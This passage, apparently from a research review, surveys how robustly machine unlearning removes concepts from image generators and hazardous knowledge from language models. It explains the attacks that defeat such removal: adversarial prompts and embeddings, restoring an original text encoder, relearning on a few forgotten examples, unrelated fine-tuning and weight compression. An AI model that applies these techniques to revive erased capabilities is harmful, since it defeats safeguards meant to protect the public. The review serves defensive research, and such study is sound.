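Styles and objects were easier to erase robustly than nudity. For Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn had an ASR of 2%, compared with 36% for ESD, and an FID of 16.96. For churches, its ASR was 6% (three of the 50 test prompts), compared with 60% for ESD. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for these targets, while nudity required many more layers.

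The text encoder is a separate part, so the team could also put the repaired version into other models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a closely related model, it lowered the ASR for nudity from 95.74% to 16.20%. It protected two customised models much less, lowering the ASR from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper.

### Stronger attacks and outside tests

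All these results assume that the attacker writes a text prompt. An attacker with access to the model's internals can instead supply an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a piece of text) that corresponds to no actual words. Against this attack, AdvUnlearn's ASR for nudity rose to 39.44%. The relative increase was larger for objects, from 6% to 36% for churches and from 14% to 48% for parachutes. For Van Gogh's style, the ASR rose from 2% to 28%. AdvUnlearn makes a concept harder to reach through text, but much of the concept remains in the model.

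Later papers by other groups report mixed results even for text. In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn and measured attack success rates of 4.69% for nudity, 7.81% for churches and 53.12% for Van Gogh. The nudity result is better than the original paper's, and the Van Gogh result is much worse. Their style test may have been harsher, since ESD also did worse on it than in the original paper. But ESD's rate roughly doubled, from 36% to 69.38%, while AdvUnlearn's rose more than twenty-fold, from 2%. A harsher test alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, and a single figure such as 2% is weak evidence of how AdvUnlearn will do on other prompts for the same style.

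SafeRedir is an add-on that works without changing the generator's weights. At each step, it checks the prompt's embedding and the half-finished image, and shifts the embedding towards a safe meaning if it detects a problem. Its ASR was 9.38% for nudity, 50.16% for Van Gogh and 3.12% for churches. This was lower than AdvUnlearn's on two of the three targets, though only narrowly on style. Liu and colleagues also noticed side effects of AdvUnlearn that FID may not capture. In one image, flowers and plants had replaced a lake that was in the prompt.

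AdvUnlearn does very well against adversarial prompts that attackers prepared in advance. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, tested it on three collections of such prompts for nudity and found an average ASR of 1.38%, compared with 4.03% for SalUn and 32.62% for ESD. Their own method, which also retrains only the text encoder, reached 1.14% with slightly better image quality. It trains a second network to distinguish prompts that name the concept from harmless versions of them, and adjusts the encoder until that network can no longer tell them apart. This takes about five seconds, and the speed is a much bigger improvement on AdvUnlearn than the 0.24-point drop in ASR. The method also works on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it cut the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49%.

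Li, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to editing the UNet in *AEGIS*. They argue that erasing one word leaves related words intact. After ESD removed "nudity", the model's predictions for "sexual" and "erotic" had barely changed. AEGIS therefore searches during training for a target near the centre of the whole concept and steers the model away from it. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, its attack success rate (ASR) was 8.45% for nudity, 12% for Van Gogh and 6% for churches, compared with 64.79%, 38% and 58% for AdvUnlearn.

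Those margins are misleading because Li and colleagues compared only UNets, which meant testing the weaker version of AdvUnlearn. AEGIS is better on nudity, worse on Van Gogh and equal on churches when compared with the original paper's results for the text encoder (21.13%, 2% and 6%). It still shows that a UNet can be far more robust than the AdvUnlearn experiments suggested, although its ASR for nudity rose to 26.76% on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

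Measured robustness depends on the attack as much as on the defence. In *M-ErasureBench*, adversarial prompts seemed to have almost no effect on Receler, which adds adversarially trained modules to the UNet. The concept appeared in 15.0% of images with ordinary prompts and 14.8% with adversarial ones. In the AEGIS tests on nudity, however, Receler's ASR was 20.42% under the Ring-A-Bell attack and 64.79% under UnlearnDiffAtk. Results also depend on chance, because each image starts from random noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore repeats its Ring-A-Bell test with 20 different starting points, and trains models on problematic starting noise. The toolkit from Mansi and colleagues should make comparisons easier, because it tests all its techniques, including AdvUnlearn, against the same three attacks.

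### Swapping the text encoder back

Anyone who can replace a model's text encoder can undo AdvUnlearn. The method leaves the UNet untouched, so restoring the old encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives back exactly the original model, with its attack success rate of 100%. In the transfer experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same UNet produced nudity in 95.74% of attacks with its own encoder and 16.20% with the repaired one. Keeping the old encoder secret would not help, because it is a version of CLIP that OpenAI has published separately.

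AdvUnlearn, TEA and SafeRedir therefore protect only models that a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone who has a copy of the model can switch SafeRedir off. A method that changes the UNet, such as AEGIS, offers more protection if the developer never releases the original UNet, because there is then no original to restore. Anyone who wanted the erased ability back would have to retrain the model, and Farashah and colleagues leave resistance to such relearning as an open problem for their own method.

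## Unlearning that withstands further training

A model is robust to weight changes if it still cannot produce the removed material after someone alters its weights. Robustness to prompts does not guarantee this, because a prompt can only elicit what the current weights can produce, while further training can change the weights until the model produces the removed material again.

In a relearning attack, someone does this on purpose:

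minimise over δ: relearning loss(θ + δ), computed on a few forgotten examples.

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights and δ is the change the attacker's training makes to them. Weight changes can also undo unlearning by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task or compresses it by storing each weight with fewer digits. Zhang's papers on this problem deal with language models.

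### Forgetting in language models

These papers all use the recipe of a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, and differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest choice, often ruins the model because it never lets up. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which a team led by Ruiqi Zhang introduced in 2024, reduces the pressure as forgetting proceeds. Its loss for one text simplifies to

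(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability the model now gives the text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. With β = 1, the push to lower the text's log-probability has strength 1 at the start, when r = 1. It falls to about 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely. Gradient ascent would still be pushing at full strength.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead pushes the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten toward a random vector. Its forget loss is ‖h(x) − c·u‖², where h(x) is the representation of such a text x at one layer, u is the random vector and c scales it.

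The team that introduced RMU, led by Nathaniel Li, also built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test that most of these papers use. It consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning effectiveness is one minus the model's accuracy, so a model that guesses among four options scores about 0.75. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model in many of the experiments, scores 0.36 on the biology questions before unlearning. To check that the model stays useful, researchers use MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which it starts at 0.58.

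### Choosing weights with WAGLE

SalUn selects weights by their effect on the forgetting loss alone. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, a paper that Jinghan Jia led and Zhang co-authored, also take into account that the model must stay useful. They pose this as a bi-level problem. The upper level measures how much the forget loss changes when one weight grows slightly, and the lower level readjusts the weights to keep the retain loss as low as possible. An exact answer would need a huge table of second derivatives, so the team replaced that table with a single number, γ. The score of a weight then becomes

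score = θf − (1/γ)rf,

where θ is the weight's value, and f and r are the slopes of the forget loss and the retain loss for that weight. The first term is the direct effect on forgetting, and the second is the effect of the readjustment.

For example, if γ = 1, a weight of 0.5 with a forget slope of 0.4 and a retain slope of 0.1 has a score of 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If its retain slope is 0.5 instead, the score is zero because the readjustment cancels the direct effect. WAGLE trains the weights with the largest absolute scores and freezes the rest.

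The value of γ largely determines which term matters. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for WMDP and for TOFU, a test in which a model must forget some of the invented authors it has learned about. This value multiplies the second term by a million. For two other tasks they used 10⁴ and 10⁶, which almost removes the term.

WAGLE mainly improves utility. On TOFU, adding it to NPO raised the average forgetting score only from 0.958 to 0.960, but utility rose from 0.562 to 0.619. On WMDP, adding it to NPO raised effectiveness, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, from 0.687 to 0.703, and MMLU accuracy from 0.375 to 0.503. With GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, WMDP effectiveness rose from 0.656 to 0.687 and MMLU accuracy from 0.446 to 0.553. The NPO comparison on WMDP is imperfect because plain NPO ran with λ = 4 and the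 WAGLE version with λ = 1. A higher λ should favour utility, though, so this difference probably doesn't explain WAGLE's lead.

WAGLE selects which weights to train, but it worked best when it trained 80% to 95% of them, so its benefit comes from protecting the small remainder. Jia and colleagues measured forgetting and usefulness but did not test whether the forgetting survives relearning.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

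Fan and colleagues, again including Zhang, addressed relearning directly in 2025. They treat it as a contest like adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the weights and not the input:

minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss(θ).

The number ρ limits how far the attacker may move the weights, measured as the total distance across all of them. Apart from the retain term, this is the objective of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models perform better on new data.

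For a small change, a straight line approximates the forget loss:

forget loss(θ + δ) ≈ forget loss(θ) + δ · g,

where g is the gradient of the forget loss. The attacker does the most damage by moving as far as allowed in the direction of g, so the worst perturbation is δ* = ρg/‖g‖. Substituting it gives

worst-case forget loss ≈ forget loss(θ) + ρ‖g‖.

Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of 0.20, but the gradient norm ‖g‖ is 1 for the first and 20 for the second. They are equally good by the ordinary unlearning objective. With ρ = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.21 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the first is better by the SAM objective. Very close to a minimum, both gradients would be small, and the models would differ in curvature, which is how quickly the gradient grows as the weights move.

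In each training step, the program computes g, shifts the weights by δ*, and computes the gradient again at the shifted weights. It then updates the unshifted weights using this second gradient and the gradient of the retain loss. This adds one gradient computation per step.

The table gives effectiveness on the WMDP biology questions before and after relearning. The last column shows the results of the 20-example attack with three passes through the same examples.

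| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO+SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GradDiff+SAM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RMU+SAM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

SAM slows relearning but does not prevent it. After relearning on 20 examples, NPO+SAM loses 0.04, compared with 0.17 for plain NPO. After 60 examples, plain NPO is back at almost exactly the original model's 0.36, and NPO+SAM has lost about three quarters of its gain. Sixty examples are still very few, and an attacker who has 60 can probably find more. New examples also weaken NPO+SAM more than repeated ones do, since three passes over 20 examples leave it at 0.59.

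NPO and NPO+SAM both score far below the original model's 0.58 on MMLU. Most of this loss of general knowledge occurs with NPO alone, so it is easy to miss when comparing the two methods. RMU keeps nearly all of the original score but is much less resistant to relearning.

Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss, including using random perturbations instead of the worst one and averaging the weights during training. All four beat plain NPO after relearning. After relearning on 60 examples, they scored between 0.40 and 0.43, not far below SAM's 0.45.

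### Small perturbations and real fine-tuning

The straight-line approximation holds only near the starting point, and ρ = 0.01 is a very small distance. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves almost every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 7 billion weights, the total distance is about 0.8, or roughly 80 times ρ. This is a rough estimate for one step, and a real attack takes many. The min-max problem therefore gives little information about where fine-tuning ends up, and the case for SAM depends on the experiments.

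SAM may help at these distances because the flat region extends well beyond ρ. Fan and colleagues plotted the loss around each unlearned model and found it much smoother with SAM. However, they moved the weights in random directions, so the plots don't show how the loss changes in the directions an attacker would use to restore the knowledge.

Training against larger perturbations can make unlearning more resistant to relearning, but the model also loses more of the knowledge it should keep. On MUSE Books, a test of forgetting the Harry Potter novels, Fan and colleagues measured how much of the text a model could still reproduce word for word. All the unlearned models scored zero before relearning. Afterward, plain NPO scored 67.52, while SAM scored 70.9 with ρ = 0.001, 58.38 with ρ = 0.01, and 52.96 with ρ = 0.1. The smallest ρ therefore gave no protection by this measure. The largest gave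 the most, but it also cut the model's score on knowledge it should keep from 35.48 to 23.91.

Protection against weight changes also helped against adversarial prompts. When the team added adversarial text to the WMDP questions, NPO lost much of its effectiveness, while NPO+SAM lost none. They attribute the difference to the first few words of the answer, where NPO had barely changed the original model's predictions and NPO+SAM had changed them more.

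### How many weights to change

In these experiments RMU was the weakest method under attack, with or without SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU editing only layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model, while an attacker can retrain all of them. In support, they found that RMU resisted relearning better when SAM perturbed layers 1 to 7 rather than only the three edited layers. This is suggestive, but the experiment changed which layers SAM perturbed, not which layers RMU edited. RMU also uses a different forget loss from NPO, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the number of edited layers.

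Limiting unlearning to selected weights protects usefulness, but if the explanation is right, it also leaves the attacker free to use weights that the defender never touched. Fan and colleagues tested neither SalUn nor WAGLE, so extending this concern to them is an inference. The concern seems slight for WAGLE, which trains most of the network. It is more serious for SalUn, which freezes about half the weights by default, although SalUn chooses individual weights and can spread its changes over many layers.

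### Fine-tuning for unrelated tasks

A company that adapts an unlearned model to solve school mathematics problems has no wish to restore its knowledge of pathogens, but may do so anyway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, with Yihua Zhang as second author, try to prevent this by adding a penalty during unlearning:

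unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the other task's loss with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The number w is an artificial scale factor on the model's output. When the slope is zero, rescaling the output slightly would not improve the other task. This is an easily computed sign that fine-tuning on that task is likely to change the model less. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training models whose predictions remain reliable across different settings.

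The team used only one extra dataset for the penalty, the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and then fine-tuned the unlearned models on six tasks ranging from news classification to spotting paraphrases. Without the penalty, this fine-tuning reduced RMU's effectiveness on WMDP from 0.68 to an average of 0.42. With the penalty, it fell only to 0.65, and the model learned the new tasks about as well. For NPO, the penalty raised the average after fine-tuning from 0.47 to 0.56. Adding two more datasets to the penalty did not improve the results further.

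On a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the invariance method matched TAR, a defence that simulates attacks throughout training, with both averaging 0.70. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train, while the invariance method took 118. Plain NPO took 15 minutes and averaged 0.61.

SAM did better on deliberate relearning, which is a harder test. After retraining on 60 forgotten examples, NPO with the invariance penalty fell from 0.56 to 0.50, while NPO+SAM fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to the fact that it was designed with this attack in mind.

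The invariance paper's figures for SAM differ sharply from those in the paper that introduced SAM for unlearning. In the SAM paper, training on the same number of examples lowered NPO+SAM from 0.74 to 0.45 and RMU+SAM from 0.66 to 0.40. In the invariance paper, RMU+SAM fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. Both papers used Zephyr-7B-beta and one pass through the examples, and plain NPO and RMU ended at almost the same scores in each. The NPO models differed at the start because the invariance paper's unlearning was gentler and preserved more general knowledge, but that cannot explain the RMU result. SAM's protection therefore seems to depend heavily on details of the training or the attack.

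### Simpler optimisers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, another paper with Yihua Zhang as second author, leave the loss alone and change the algorithm that minimises it. Most unlearning uses exact gradients. A zeroth-order optimiser estimates them by moving all the weights a little in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses:

estimated gradient = [loss(θ + μu) − loss(θ − μu)] / (2μ) × u,

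averaged over several random directions. The number μ is the size of the move. On average, this follows the slope of a smoothed loss that takes in the neighbourhood of the current weights, so cruder information brings some of the flatness that SAM seeks.

Used alone, the zeroth-order method unlearned less effectively at first but resisted relearning better than the other optimisers. It also gave the lowest utility on MUSE Books, so damage to the model may partly explain its low score after relearning. The team therefore alternated it with Adam for equal numbers of steps, ending with the zeroth-order method. On MUSE Books and WMDP, this hybrid unlearned about as well as SAM or better, and it resisted relearning better. In longer attacks on WMDP, the zeroth-order method alone resisted relearning better than the hybrid.

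The hybrid also did better than SAM when Lang and colleagues compressed the models to four bits per weight. Such compression can restore unlearned text without any training.

### Why relearning is so quick

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), an independent group, offer an explanation for the weakness these defences share. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, they broke the model's internal representations of forgotten texts into separate directions and ranked these by how much the texts vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changes the model along those directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions.

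Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that an attack reverses along one direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If cT = 1, a direction with variance 4 recovers 98% of the way, and one with variance 0.04 recovers only 4%. Xiao and colleagues count SAM among the methods that work mainly along dominant directions. If so, SAM smooths the loss but still places most of the forgetting where an attacker can most cheaply undo it.

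Their test also distinguishes hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge, following a design by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%, choosing the split so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other. If the held-out facts come back, they were probably in the weights all along. On cybersecurity questions, RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but this attack raised it to 54.6%, so the removal was almost entirely superficial.

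Xiao and colleagues' method subtracts the dominant directions before computing the forget loss. Adding it to RMU alone hardly helped, and accuracy after the attack was 53.9%. The best result came from combining it with two techniques from other researchers: a forget loss that disrupts the layers thought to store facts, and a filter that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The attack raised that combination's accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%. Most of the gain came from the filter, since adding it to the same forget loss had already lowered accuracy after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%. The full combination scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model, which shows that unlearning can be made much more resistant with little loss of general knowledge.

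### Gaps in the evaluations

All the WMDP scores above come from multiple-choice questions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) argue in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study from Liu's group without Zhang, that such scores often overstate success and miss damage to the model's free-form answers. After unlearning with NPO, for example, a model can write poorly but still get a passable MMLU score. They also criticise TOFU and MUSE, which first train the model on the material it will have to forget. This training itself reduces general ability, which makes it harder to tell how much harm unlearning does.

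The study also distinguishes relearning on forgotten material from fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Methods in NPO's family generally resist relearning better, while those in RMU's family generally resist unrelated fine-tuning better. This is consistent with RMU's poor results under relearning, but it conflicts with the invariance paper, where unrelated fine-tuning hurt RMU much more than NPO. The newer study used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the invariance paper's main experiments used Zephyr, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

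Unlearning can also leave knowledge in the reasoning that a model writes before answering. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), Wang, Fan and colleagues, including third author Yihua Zhang, applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, but a second language model, used as a judge, found relevant knowledge in 19.7% of the written reasoning. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning reduced leakage only to 18.9%.

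Their method, R²MU, scrambles the representations of both the forgotten text and the reasoning. It cut the leaks to 1.02%. On its own, this step also reduced the model's scores on three mathematics and science tests to zero, so the team added a term that preserves the model's representations of worked mathematics solutions. The average on those tests then rose to 52.6%, close to the original 52.7%. Wang and colleagues say they did not explore whether the removal survives attacks or further fine-tuning.

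### Fine-tuning image generators

People often fine-tune image generators to add a face or a style, which could revive erased concepts, much as unrelated fine-tuning revives knowledge in language models. Zhang's joint papers offer only indirect evidence of this. The best is the rebound effect in UnlearnCanvas, because each later removal is further training aimed at something else. The rebound suggests that erased styles can return without anyone training on them, but it does not show how often ordinary fine-tuning would revive them.

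AdvUnlearn's weaker protection in customised models doesn't settle the question, because the customisation came before the repair and not after it.
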